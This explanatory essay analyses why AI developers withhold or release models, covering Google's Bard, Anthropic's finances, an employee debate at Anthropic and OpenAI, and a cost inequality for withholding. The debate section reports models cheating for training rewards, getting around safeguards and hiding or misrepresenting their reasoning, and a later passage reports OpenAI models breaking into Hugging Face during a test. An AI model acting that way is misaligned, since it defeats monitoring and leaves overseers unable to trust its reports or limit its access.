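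After announcing a model, Google could put off releasing it while no rival product threatened its search business. It presented LaMDA, a model for conversation, in May 2021 and let some people try limited demonstrations in 2022. Executives told staff that a chatbot's mistakes could hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's. Google began opening Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, to the public in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Once ChatGPT threatened its search business, Google had much more to lose by withholding the model.

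Anthropic has much less freedom because it relies on sales. It agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing once all the capacity is available, expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of about $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

Anthropic also had $131 billion in cash before the share offering, by Mowshowitz's estimate, and the offering raised another $93.5 billion. The total, about $225 billion, is roughly half of what Anthropic has to pay by 2030 under its long-term contracts. It could therefore withhold a model for months without running out of money, but it couldn't stop selling models for years unless investors gave it much more.

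Exclusive use is valuable to Anthropic too. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and it says in the prospectus that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. It needs customers to pay for the chips, but it also needs some of those chips for research.

A developer without a product gives up little by withholding a model. It has no customers to disappoint, and it would have to build a sales business before it could earn much. Safe Superintelligence raised $3 billion without releasing or announcing a model, so it evidently didn't need to make claims about a model's capabilities to make up for a lack of sales. It would face more pressure to sell if its investors lost patience or it needed far more computing power.

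### The debate at OpenAI and Anthropic

By November 2026, some Anthropic and OpenAI employees were discussing whether to keep future models internal permanently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Her Axios article drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

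The employees' reasons were about controlling the models. A more capable model may find ways to earn its training rewards by cheating or getting around a safeguard. Researchers have tried to catch this by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. But according to Mills' sources, some of the strongest internal models hide their reasoning or give a misleading version of it.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training. It said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

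Neither company said it would stop releasing its strongest models. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own, because the whole industry would have to take part. A company could still hold back a particular model without slowing its development of stronger ones.

The sources were anonymous, and Mills did not say how many employees held each view. Two dozen people are a small part of the two companies' staff, and some of the two dozen worked elsewhere. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a reporter. The report is good evidence that the debate was happening, but not that most employees wanted to keep the models internal.

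Parekh suggests that insiders' views differ from the public's partly because insiders use far more computing power than an ordinary subscriber can. But this doesn't show that the models would be safe to release, because if they were sold through an API at the current top price, any business could buy the 31 million tokens in his example for about $1,240.

Some insiders favoured a compromise in which companies would keep their strongest models internal but offer some of their abilities through products for business, science or mathematics, according to BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'*. A drug company might, for instance, get help designing molecules without being able to give the model any task it liked. The developer would then lose less revenue by withholding the full model, much as it does when it sells a weaker version.

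Some employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Both companies had received enormous attention for unreleased models over the previous year, and Levent Alpöge had announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis four days earlier. The employees evidently didn't think this publicity had removed the commercial reasons for release. They may not have known the executives' plans, but they were closer to the decisions than most outsiders.

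### Telling caution from competition

A developer that withholds a dangerous model and publicises it may be doing so only because of the danger. Let *H* be the cost that the developer expects to avoid by not releasing the model, including accidents, lawsuits and any harm to others that it cares about. Withholding is then better if

*I* + *H* > *R* + (1 − *s*)*N*.

Suppose *I* is only $8 billion, while *R* and *N* are still $10 billion and $8 billion. Without a safety concern, no announcement could make withholding worthwhile. If *H* is $5 billion, withholding is worthwhile when an announcement supplies more than 62.5% of *N*. Without an announcement, *H* would have to be more than $10 billion. Publicity can therefore reduce what a developer gives up by withholding a model, even if its concern about safety is sincere.

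Outsiders can't tell from the decision to withhold a model how much each reason mattered, but the developer's internal use of the model offers some evidence. A company that wants only a lead over its rivals would use the model internally as much as possible. One worried about the model's behaviour should restrict internal use too, since that can also cause harm, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. OpenAI paused some training and internal work in August and September 2026, which a desire for a competitive lead doesn't explain, though political pressure might.

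The effect of publicity would be easier to see if a developer announced a model without claiming that it was dangerous. OpenAI's Olympiad model of July 2025 comes close to such a case. The announcement may have made it easier to keep one experimental model internal, but OpenAI released GPT-5 within three weeks, so it clearly still wanted to sell its main models.

Some disclosures about unreleased models serve both safety and publicity. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published perplexity measurements showing the company's progress in the early stage of training (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Perplexity is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Pachocki wrote that the figures would give competitors a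 clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but that the industry's need for shared safety measures mattered more.

Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's next internal model was well ahead of GPT-6.2 on perplexity. Investors could therefore learn from a safety proposal that OpenAI had a stronger model coming, but not how much more useful it would be, because perplexity doesn't reflect the later stages of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had about the same perplexity, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart and customers could do far more with the newer one.
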